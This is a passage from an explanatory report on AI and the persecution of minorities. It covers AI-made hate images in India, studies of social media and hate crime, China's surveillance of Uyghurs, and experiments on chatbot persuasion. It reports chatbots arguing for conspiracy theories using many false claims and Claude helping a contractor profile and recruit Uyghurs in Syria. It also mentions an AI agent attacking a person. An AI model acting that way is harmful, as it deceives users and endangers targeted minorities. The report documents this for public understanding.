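The researchers checked each post manually. That is probably enough to identify AI-made Ghibli imitations, but people make mistakes with realistic pictures and ordinary digital art, so the count could be somewhat too high or too low. In an earlier investigation, the Indian fact-checking site BOOM tried to match hateful images to particular tools and concluded that some very likely came from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E.

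The accounts posted few such images before June 2024, when the number began to rise sharply, with peaks in September 2024 and March 2025. The researchers think easier access to image generators was a key cause and point out that OpenAI built DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT in September 2023. But the rise began nine months later, and both peaks had more immediate causes. The Rail Jihad theory was circulating in September 2024, and people across the internet were making Ghibli-style pictures in March 2025.

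The count also doesn't measure how much hate AI added, because it leaves out the same accounts' other hateful posts. If their owners switched from Photoshop to AI, the number of AI images would have risen while the amount of hate stayed the same. BOOM's investigation offers a little evidence of a real effect. On the X account of Panchjanya, a Hindu nationalist magazine, posts with AI-made images got more than three times as many comments and views as its regular posts. But the magazine may have used AI images for its most provocative stories, which could explain the difference.

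The researchers reported 187 posts that they thought clearly broke the platforms' rules, 108 of them on X, 42 on Instagram and 37 on Facebook. By the time they published their findings, X had removed one post, and Instagram and Facebook had removed none.

### Party videos and the counts from 2026

Political parties post such material too. On 15 September 2025, the Assam branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, posted an AI-made video titled "Assam without BJP". SabrangIndia's *Manufactured Realities* reports that the video showed Muslims seizing land, running beef stalls and turning the state's landmarks into Islamic sites, and warned of a "90% Muslim population". Muslims make up about a third of Assam's people.

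The Wire reported that the party used the video to attack its rival, the Congress party, which complained to the police three days later. A retired judge and a journalist asked the Supreme Court to have the video removed. The court issued notice, a formal request for the other side to respond, according to Scroll's *SC issues notice on plea seeking removal of AI-generated video*.

In February 2026 an AI-generated video showed Assam's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma of the BJP, shooting at Muslims. Al Jazeera's *AI video of Assam CM Sarma shooting Muslims causes outrage in India* reported that the Congress party said the video amounted to a call for "mass violence and genocide". The Muslim News reported that the BJP deleted the video.

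A large party could have paid an animator for either film, so AI mainly saved it time and money. The audience came from the party's own followers. Because official accounts posted the videos, Congress and the petitioners could name an opponent, an advantage Scott Shambaugh lacked because he did not know whose agent had attacked him.

Other forms of hate have continued to grow. *Hate Speech Events in India 2025* (2026), from the center's India Hate Lab project, recorded 1,318 hate speech events in 2025, up 13% from 1,165 in 2024. Of these, 1,278 (97%) first appeared on social media, compared with 85% the year before. The center also found 523 songs inciting violence against Muslims and Christians on four streaming services, according to Scroll's *Streaming platforms profit from Hindutva ‘hate music’, fail to enforce moderation policies* (2026).

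In November 2026, the Malayalam newspaper Siraj Daily reported that the Indian civil rights group APCR had counted 322 attacks on Muslims but only 83 hate speeches in nine months. At India Hate Lab's rate, there would be almost a thousand speeches in nine months, so the two groups must be counting very different things. Their figures cover speeches and attacks, not AI images, so we can't use them to tell whether such images have become more numerous since the 2025 study.

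### What Facebook outages did to attacks on refugees

It is hard to find out whether hateful posts cause violence. A shocking crime can set off both angry posts and revenge attacks, and places with more hateful people will tend to have more of both. The best studies avoid this problem by using chance events that changed how much social media people saw. All of them use data from before AI image generators spread.

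Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 incidents against refugees in Germany between January 2015 and February 2017, including arson, assault and damage to refugees' homes. They measured online hostility in each week by the number of posts containing the word "refugee" on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. To measure local exposure, they used the share of a town's residents who were active on that page. Then they looked at what happened when Facebook broke down. An outage keeps people from seeing posts but doesn't change their opinions or the news. In simplified form, their model was:

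attacks = *β* × (users × posts) + *λ* × (users × posts × outage) + other factors

Here *β* is the extra rise in attacks in places with many AfD page users when posts about refugees increase. *λ* is the change in that link during an outage. If the posts help cause attacks, *β* should be positive and *λ* negative. Müller and Schwarz estimated 0.398 for *β* and −0.327 for *λ*, so the outages removed about four fifths of the link. When they controlled for more differences between towns, the outages removed all of it.

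Overall, there were about 40% fewer attacks in weeks with a major Facebook outage. That figure is uncertain because there were only eight such weeks, and the comparison doesn't adjust for other events in them. The estimate of *λ* does, but its simplest version just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Müller and Schwarz also ran the analysis 500 times with eight randomly chosen weeks in place of the real ones, and 95% of those runs gave a weaker result.

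Local internet failures are further evidence of this. In 313 cases where a municipality's internet was badly disrupted for a week, attacks were about 70% lower than average. The drop was no larger in places that used the internet more, though it should have been if attacks fell because people were busy getting their connections repaired.

Posts on the AfD page about Muslims, Islam or Jews did not predict attacks on refugees. The study had no data on attacks against Muslims as such, so this result offers little reassurance for Indian Muslims. It suggests that posts about a particular group lead to attacks on that group, which is the worry in India.

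### Social media and hate crime in Russia

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) uses chance differences between cities in the use of VKontakte (VK), Russia's main social network. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006 while he was a student in Saint Petersburg. The first users were mostly his fellow students, who then brought in friends and relatives from home. Cities that happened to have sent more students to his university in those years therefore had more VK users long afterwards. To rule out other differences between the cities as the explanation, the researchers controlled for the number of students each had sent a few years earlier and later.

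A 10% increase in VK users led to 21.7% more ethnic hate crimes in the cities where a nationalist party had done best in 2003, before VK existed, but had no effect where that party had little support. The increase in hate crimes was greater for those with several perpetrators, which suggests that VK helped violent people find each other.

VK also seems to have changed opinions. In 2018 the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 people in 124 cities. Few people admit to hating an ethnic group, so each person saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, saw a list that also included a statement of dislike towards some ethnicities. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agreed with that statement. By this measure, a 10% increase in VK users raised the share of hostile people by 9.5%. People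 did not become more willing to admit such views when asked directly, so an ordinary opinion poll would have missed the change.

From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that anti-refugee incidents then fell by 1% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between towns) in AfD followers per resident. They also compared Germany with a weighted mix of other countries and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes of all kinds a year.

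The effect was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals, and social media users' attitudes to refugees did not improve, so the law seems to have worked mainly by making attacks harder to organise. The 1% is also much smaller than the 40% from the outages. The two numbers measure different things, but one possible explanation is that a network's ability to connect people matters more than any particular post. If so, many new images would matter less than the groups and channels through which people share them.

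### Myanmar

The worst violence that people link to online hate is the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. The chair of a UN fact-finding mission told the Human Rights Council that attacks beginning in August 2017 drove three quarters of a million people into Bangladesh and killed at least 10,000 (speech summarized in UN Geneva, 2018).

The mission called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as a "useful instrument" for people seeking to spread hate. For most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet, according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). Earlier that year the mission's chair had gone further, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). But the mission's report said that the extent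 to which posts had led to real violence still had to be examined, Euronews (2018) reported. Facebook later conceded that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

The mission named the army's commander-in-chief and five generals as the main suspects. Soldiers ordered to burn a village do not need Facebook posts to prompt them. The posts may still have encouraged civilians to join in, or made the public less likely to object, but nobody can measure that effect from one catastrophe in one country. The people who spread the hatred also did so without image generators.

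### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

A picture of a Muslim sabotaging a train can only hint at a conspiracy, but a chatbot can argue that one exists and answer objections. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory. In most versions, the model was allowed to lie.

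| Model | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with almost no safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o's normal safeguards made hardly any difference. Telling it to be accurate helped much more, partly because it then sometimes argued against the theory. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations without being told to, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. So a developer can largely prevent this use of a model, though three of the four developers tested in early 2026 had not done so.

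The three newer models that complied changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had. This may mean that the danger grows with capability, although the participants came from separate samples. Claude had the largest effect, even though a smaller share of its claims in favour of the theories were false (about 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini).

Two other results are more encouraging. In the first experiment, after a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. In the fourth, participants also wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they were to share it. Conversations against the theories cut the share willing to post in favour of them by 24 percentage points, while conversations in favour raised it by at most 9, an increase that could be due to chance. As in Russia, people's private beliefs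 changed more than what they would say in public, and people who believe a rumour but won't repeat it are much less useful to a propagandist.

Costello and colleagues did not measure hostility to a religious or ethnic group, so we can only guess that someone who comes to believe in Love Jihad would think worse of Muslims. The participants also had a whole conversation about a theory they already half believed, which is very different from scrolling past a picture.

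### From a cheap image to an assault

For AI images to cause violence, several things have to happen in turn, and the evidence for each is of uneven quality.

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap tools lead to more hate images | AI images from 297 Indian accounts rose from mid-2024 | Inferred, because nobody counted the accounts' other posts |
| The images attract more attention | One magazine's AI posts got three times the views | Measured for one account, without ruling out other causes |
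| People who see them become more hostile | VK raised hostility in Russia; chatbots raised belief in conspiracies | Measured for a network and for conversations, inferred for images |
| Hostile material leads to more attacks | Outages in Germany, VK in Russia | Measured for access to social media, inferred for extra posts |

Few reports directly link AI-made content to violence, and those that do are weak evidence. Kumar (2026), in *How AI Was Misused To Create Communal Clashes*, blames a fake AI video for clashes between religious communities in India in September 2026. This is a short article on an entertainment and politics site, and a single report can't show whether the clashes would have happened anyway.

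The Russian estimate doesn't carry over directly to AI-made images, because it measures the effect of a 10% increase in VK users, who gained new contacts as well as new material to look at. People who are already online gain only the material. Suppose a strongly nationalist city has 100 hate crimes a year and AI increases the hateful material its residents see by 10% (both figures are invented). Applying the Russian estimate would give about 22 more crimes. But AI might add only one or two if contacts account for nearly all the effect in Russia, while the number could be closer to 22 if persuasion does. No existing study has established which explanation is right.

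### Whether hate was ever short of pictures

Sceptics could argue that the supply of images never limited propagandists. A picture of a snake in a skullcap is obviously not a photograph, and could be drawn by hand. People who wanted a more realistic fake could put a false caption on an old photo. On this view, propagandists need an audience that wants the material and a way to reach it.

Much of the evidence fits this view. VK had no effect on hate crime where nationalism was weak, and the German law reduced attacks without changing attitudes. In India the images came from accounts that had built their followings on hate, and established outlets such as OpIndia and Panchjanya helped to spread them. If the people behind these accounts and outlets already had as much material as their followers would look at, cheaper production mainly saved them money.

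AI makes propaganda easier to produce, which lets it reach people whom older material did not. India has dozens of widely spoken languages, and a propagandist can now adapt a video for a smaller one as easily as for Hindi. After gunmen killed Hindu tourists at Pahalgam in Kashmir in 2025, AI-made images falsely showed Indian Muslims celebrating. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found that disinformation in several languages spread faster than anyone could verify it. The material helped both Hindu and Islamist extremists.

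That argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the new audience. The Indian study covered only Hindi and English. It also suggests that Ghibli-style images broaden the appeal of hate to younger people, which is plausible, but the number of likes doesn't show how old the viewers are.

The sceptics are probably right about ordinary weeks, but less so about the days after a massacre or a train crash. People then look for someone to blame, and propagandists can use an AI image to blame Muslims within the hour, before the police or reporters know what happened. After the 2024 stabbings in Southport, England, people used AI images and false claims about the attacker to stir up unrest. Müller and Schwarz found that posts about refugees had a weaker link to attacks in weeks when a football championship or Brexit dominated the news. Public attention therefore seems to matter a great deal, and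 AI makes it easier for propagandists to publish images while it lasts.

As with Grok's pictures, a better image model would make the cartoons and pin-ups little more harmful. Better video models could do more damage in a crisis, because a convincing fake film of an atrocity is harder to make than a cartoon and people are more likely to act on it. But the film still has to reach an audience, so the platforms have more control over this harm than the makers of image tools do, especially now that open-weight image models run on home computers.

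The center recommends that platforms slow the spread of viral hateful posts, cut off advertising income and have independent auditors check their systems in different languages. It also wants every AI image to carry a hidden record of its origin. This record could expose a fake photograph of a riot, but it wouldn't help with the snake image, which offends people who know it isn't real.

Laws that force platforms to delete posts risk censorship. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that the German law drove people away from political discussion, and the platforms it covered gained about 8% more users, but they warn that damage to free speech is harder to measure than hate crime. In India, a law of this kind would raise a further problem because the governing party, the BJP, has itself posted such videos. The center proposes separate bodies to settle disputes over what should come down,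 modelled on the out-of-court procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act. These bodies would have to be independent enough to rule against the BJP.

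## China's use of AI to monitor Uyghurs

A government that wants to persecute a minority can use its own police, without needing an audience as people who post hate images do. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language and live mainly in the northwestern region of Xinjiang. Starting in late 2016, the authorities there held Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps, without the help of language models. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) calls estimates of up to a million detainees credible. The US State Department declared in 2021 that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs, which China denies, according to The Washington Times (2025).

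### The platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that gathers data about residents and alerts officials to people it flags as suspicious. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that connects officials to the platform, then hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer the app. The researchers had no password and never connected to the live system. They could see what officials had to record and many of the things that counted as suspicious, but not how the central system analysed the data.

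The app has fields for details such as the colour of a person's car and their height to the centimetre. The platform also receives data from checkpoints, parcel deliveries, cameras (some with facial recognition) and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It tracks electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Separately, the authorities collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65. Police can link all of this to a person's identity number.

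People could attract suspicion by using more electricity than normal, using a phone registered to somebody else, or leaving their home district without permission. They could also attract it by avoiding their own front door or having any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. The app also told officers to investigate people whose relatives had obtained a new phone number.

Most of these criteria do not mention religion or ethnicity, and the platform seems to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang. The persecution came from how officials used the results. The platform listed people for them to consider detaining, and official documents said that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Officials sent some people to camps or prisons, put others under house arrest, and barred others from public places or from leaving China. Detainees had no right to a lawyer, and some were tortured.

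The monitoring software was apparently quite simple. Much of it seems to have consisted of if-then rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate the driver". The system also used facial recognition, which is a form of AI, but it did not need anything close to a near-AGI model.

### The government's case

The Chinese government presents its surveillance in Xinjiang as a defence against separatism, terrorism and extremism. Attacks did occur, including a 2014 market bombing in Urumqi, the regional capital, and a militant group claimed responsibility for attacks in Urumqi and Beijing. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Officials claim that their systems target terrorists "with precision".

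A few of the app's instructions fit this account, such as those telling officers to check phones for violent videos and pay attention to the families of suicide bombers. But even if all 13,000 arrests were justified, the camps may have held more than 70 times as many people. Chinese law also defines extremism so broadly that an "abnormal" beard can count, and heavy electricity use, one of the app's criteria, is very weak evidence of a bomb plot. Human Rights Watch concludes that gathering information against genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system, and the app's criteria support that conclusion.

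### What users asked ChatGPT and Claude for

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told CNN that the Chinese Communist Party's surveillance of its own population is not new. He thinks officials now hope to do it a little better with AI. Some officials, or their contractors, have turned to American chatbots for help.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government entity, who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people on a list of "high-risk" Uyghur-related individuals were travelling. The user did not ask ChatGPT to build the tool, and OpenAI could not establish whether anyone had built it. The Washington Times suggests that the user asked only for a proposal in order to avoid detection. The user may also have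 needed only a proposal, since officials and contractors have to write them to get money.

ChatGPT could have saved this user some hours of writing but would have added little else. Matching a list of passengers against a list of suspects is an ordinary database task, and the platform in Xinjiang was already tracking people's movements in 2017.

OpenAI describes other requests from users in China in the same case study, in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and in *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”* covers an earlier case, from February 2025.

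| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fix the code of a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for Chinese security services | ChatGPT helped with the code, but the tool itself seemed to run on another company's model |
| Plan and promote a "probe" to scan social media for ethnic, religious and political content | The user did not ask ChatGPT to do the scanning |
| Find out who funded a critical X account and who organised a petition in Mongolia | ChatGPT gave only public information, without the funders or the organisers |
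| Design a system to collect posts by "key persons" and send alerts | ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data, but nothing on how to collect it |
| Plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it |

Most of this is office work, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) judged that the proposals for monitoring systems came from individuals rather than institutions. However, OpenAI sees only people who choose its American product, which they usually need special software to reach from China. A police department that runs a Chinese model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records.

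Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese state security bureau used Claude to write an internal manual on AI in surveillance. Other users in China had Claude score posts and news articles by political sensitivity and flag people for what they called "control".

One operation targeted Uyghurs in Syria, including fighters who had joined the new Syrian army. The operator, whom Anthropic tentatively identifies as a contractor for Chinese state security, knew no Arabic. Separate software collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into structured records in Chinese, with profiles of people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It then drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and acted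 as an Arabic-speaking expert, checking the operator's work. It refused several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake identities.

Many governments would try to recruit informants near an armed group they consider terrorist. But this operator also located Uyghur businesses in Syria, watched journalists in the diaspora, and planned to file false reports against some of them with social networks. The operator also identified people whose relatives were still in Xinjiang, where only the Chinese authorities could threaten them.

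The language model helped the operator much more in this case than in the travel proposal. Without it, the operator would have needed at least one trusted speaker of Syrian Arabic and several people to read the messages. Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't establish how many people the operator recruited or harmed.

### Teaching models to read Uyghur

A model has to understand Uyghur to monitor what Uyghurs write to each other. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that most commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian poorly, because so few customers would pay for these languages. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) compared open-weight models from China and the West, and found that the Chinese models did better only in Mandarin. Some of them could not even recognise Uyghur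 or Kazakh, though they were good at French and German.

The Chinese state is funding AI models that the market doesn't supply. In 2023 the education ministry established a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, which develops models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Its researchers collect text, pictures and videos that people post in those languages, and want to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would identify what people are discussing, gauge their mood and send early warnings. The laboratory justifies this on its website by claiming that some people spread false information online to undermine ethnic unity, and that this can escalate into "major, malicious incidents". The laboratory does not seem to distinguish between minorities in China and people who speak the same languages abroad, including more than a million Uyghur speakers in Central Asia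 and Turkey.

Much of Ryan and colleagues' evidence comes from laboratory websites, funding programmes and procurement notices. These are good evidence of what officials want, but weaker evidence of what works. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study of surveillance in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong based on 300,000 procurement records, to which the same caution applies.

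A year later, the gap had not closed. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) concludes that the state has made progress with minority languages, but that it has not reached the commercial models people use. The models Lopez tested still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. This is stronger evidence of weak safeguards in those languages than of weak comprehension, since a model needs some competence in Kazakh to write hate speech in it.

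Even for posts written in Chinese, AI has not replaced human censors. Software scans huge numbers of posts and deletes banned material within seconds, but Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements and found companies still hiring people for their political and cultural judgement. Police, courts and prisons are adopting AI too. The government is pushing courts to use it even to recommend sentences, which could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal.

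### How much depends on analysts

Cameras and phones collect far more than officials can read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 12 million Uyghurs in China sends 20 messages a day and that an analyst can read 2,000. Reading everything would take:

12,000,000 × 20 / 2,000 = 120,000 analysts

Human monitors would all have to read Uyghur, and the people who read it best are mostly Uyghurs, whom the government distrusts. During the crackdown in Xinjiang, the authorities also detained officials they thought disloyal, and minority officials were at particular risk.

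A model that read Uyghur well could go through all 240 million daily messages, leaving the authorities short of people to investigate messages rather than to read them. If it flagged one in a thousand, officials would have 240,000 messages to check each day. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 people, which is still a lot but far fewer than reading every message would require. The authorities would need far more if every flag led to a home visit.

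The platform in Xinjiang had already run into that second shortage, generating so many leads that one official described colleagues whose eyes were "tired and reddened" from the work. AI may now be relieving that shortage too. Anthropic reports that a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs, which once consisted of many teams of analysts, has shrunk to a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Those investigations could be shallow or wrong, but this is the clearest known example of AI replacing analysts in political surveillance.

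The history of Xinjiang counts against the theory that persecution is limited mainly by a shortage of analysts. The authorities detained up to a million people, about one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims, without a model that could read Uyghur well. They sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor people at home, roughly one for every 65 Turkic Muslims, and relied on crude rules, such as flagging people based on their electricity use. These methods were enough because the authorities were willing to detain people who had done nothing, whereas finding one bomber among millions would have required very good analysis.

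Language models would probably have added little to the mass detentions. They could add more to persecution that is hard to carry out even with many officials. Human Rights Watch doubted in 2019 that the authorities could keep up their labour-intensive investigations indefinitely. AI might let them do so, at a cost low enough that no later government would have a financial reason to stop. The authorities could also use AI to monitor smaller or calmer minorities that never seemed to justify deploying 200,000 officials, and Uyghurs abroad, where China has no checkpoints and can't send officials to stay in people's homes.

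More accurate software might deliver the precision the government promises and spare some of the people whom the old rules flagged by mistake. But it would be worse for someone who prays in secret or talks to a sister in Turkey, because the government objects to these ordinary activities and she relies on the authorities not noticing them.

The Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, gives the authorities more to look for. It makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching, forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, and requires officials to improve early warning of ethnic "risks". Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad. That is true if the government wants to catch most violations, but it may not need to, because parents who have seen a neighbour punished will watch what they say at home whether or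 not they are being monitored.

China also claims that the law applies outside its borders. Amnesty International's *China* (2026) warns that the law could strengthen the legal basis for pursuing people abroad who peacefully campaign for minority rights.

### What a state has that a stalker lacks

A stalker has to work out a woman's address from her posts or trick somebody into revealing it, but the Chinese police already have it, along with her travel bookings and perhaps her DNA. To identify someone who writes under a pseudonym, they can combine these records with the clues an AI agent finds online. They can also arrest people, so they don't have to persuade or frighten anyone by text message.

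A state can also run its own models. The user who asked ChatGPT to plan the campaign against Takaichi had links to Chinese law enforcement. The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and locally run models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, used for tasks including monitoring, profiling and translation. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign in mid-October 2025, and by the end of the month the user had returned to ask it to polish a progress report. States can also use open-weight models from abroad. OpenAI found signs that the monitoring tool from February 2025 used a version of Llama, which Meta publishes for anyone to download. Meta replied that, if so, Llama was only one of many available models, including Chinese ones.

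Refusals and bans probably still hinder such users somewhat. The operator in the Syrian case used Claude although Chinese models were available, perhaps because Claude was better at the dialect or at following a long plan. Bans also interrupt operations, and the companies' reports reveal work that the Chinese government would never disclose. Both benefits will shrink as Chinese models improve.

Foreign suppliers may have limited power to prevent this monitoring by withholding equipment. Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company, announced in February 2019 that it would stop selling DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police, but the authorities had already taken samples from millions of people. Governments need a continuing supply of AI chips, which could make those easier to withhold, but Chinese buyers can also turn to domestic suppliers. When the Tibetan branch of China Mobile, a state-owned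 phone company, wanted to move a Tibetan-language model to new servers in 2025, it asked for servers with chips from Huawei, a Chinese company.

Wider access to AI changes little for China, because its government could already afford almost any system it wanted. Better performance in minority languages matters more there. Wider access changes more for poorer governments. Anthropic found that a single consultant to Mali's security authorities had used Claude to design software for intercepting communications on all of the country's mobile networks. In the past, that would have taken a team of engineers, whom a small state might not have been able to hire.

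### Weapons that select people by appearance

Governments have always needed many people to carry out a massacre, and some of them may refuse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned for years that small autonomous weapons could remove this obstacle. He imagines cheap drones, each with a camera and a small explosive charge, that attack people who fit a description, such as men of a certain age or members of an ethnic group. Because no drone would need its own pilot, a few people could release thousands at once.

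No known attack has worked this way. Software that judged ethnicity from a face would make many mistakes, since neighbouring peoples often look alike. But errors did not stop the authorities in Xinjiang, and they might not stop somebody planning a massacre. The drones would not have to be especially intelligent, so the danger depends less on progress towards AGI than on who can buy or build them in large numbers.

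International rules could restrict that trade, though a government that meant to use such weapons on its own citizens might ignore the rules. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write the text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

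## Experiments on changing voters' minds

Someone who wants to influence a free election needs to persuade voters, because they choose in private, whereas a government that can arrest its critics has little need to persuade them. Costello and colleagues found that chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories, and researchers have run similar experiments on policies and candidates.

Campaigns exist to persuade voters, and doing so is not harmful in itself. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The harm comes when somebody lies to voters, hides who is talking to them or exploits their fears. Most of the experiments tested open persuasion, so they measured an ability that both an honest campaign and a hostile government could use.

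### What a ten-point shift means

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which took nine minutes on average. Afterwards, their ratings were on average 9.4 points higher than those of a control group who had no such conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points.

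These are points on a rating scale, not percentages of the vote. Suppose three people rate a policy at 20, 45 and 80, and a chatbot raises each rating by ten. The average rises by ten points, but only the person who moves from 45 to 55 has changed sides. Even she may vote as she always has, because the candidates differ on many other things.

### Model size, training and facts

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, suggested that bigger models would not be much more persuasive. In it, 25,982 people saw messages written by 24 models of very different sizes, and the largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which leaves little room for improvement once a model can do both.

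But those were single messages, and a conversation works better. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Size also helped somewhat in conversation. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the amounts of computation used to train two models, the best-fitting line was:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(*C*₂ / *C*₁)

A model trained with ten times the computation would gain about 1.6 points, and one trained with a hundred times as much would gain about 3.2. The trend was clear among open-weight models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance among models that companies had trained with their own methods.

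Other changes mattered as much or more:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Persuasion training, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

The persuasion training in the table used a second model, which had learned from earlier conversations to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies. This training raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group without much money could run a model about as persuasive as a leading company's model from a year earlier, and no company could refuse the group's requests.

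Personalising messages to a participant's age, party and existing views had surprisingly little effect, and helped less than supplying more facts. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points. Prompts based on moral values, or on the patient listening that some door-to-door campaigners use, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive.

When the models made more claims, they also made more mistakes. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate.

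The errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A dishonest campaign therefore gains little by asking a chatbot to lie, but it does gain if it lets the chatbot make many claims and doesn't care whether they are true.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

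*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 participants and found that the chatbots were more persuasive than the videos. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents by 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from the earlier study.

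These figures are shares of people who changed sides on a policy, so they are closer to votes than the British ratings are. In the second 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (11.8). The advice to concentrate on facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11.

Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the improvement to the models' greater general ability. That may be part of it, but the newer chatbots also wrote much more. In a typical conversation, they wrote 614 words in one experiment and 757 in the other, compared with fewer than 300 in the 2025 study.

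Safeguards rarely stopped the models from arguing politics. The researchers report that a model declined to argue its side in only one of the thousands of persuasive conversations in the 2026 study. A developer can't easily forbid political argument, because the same request could come from a student, a legitimate campaign or a foreign intelligence service.

### Chatbots against professional persuaders

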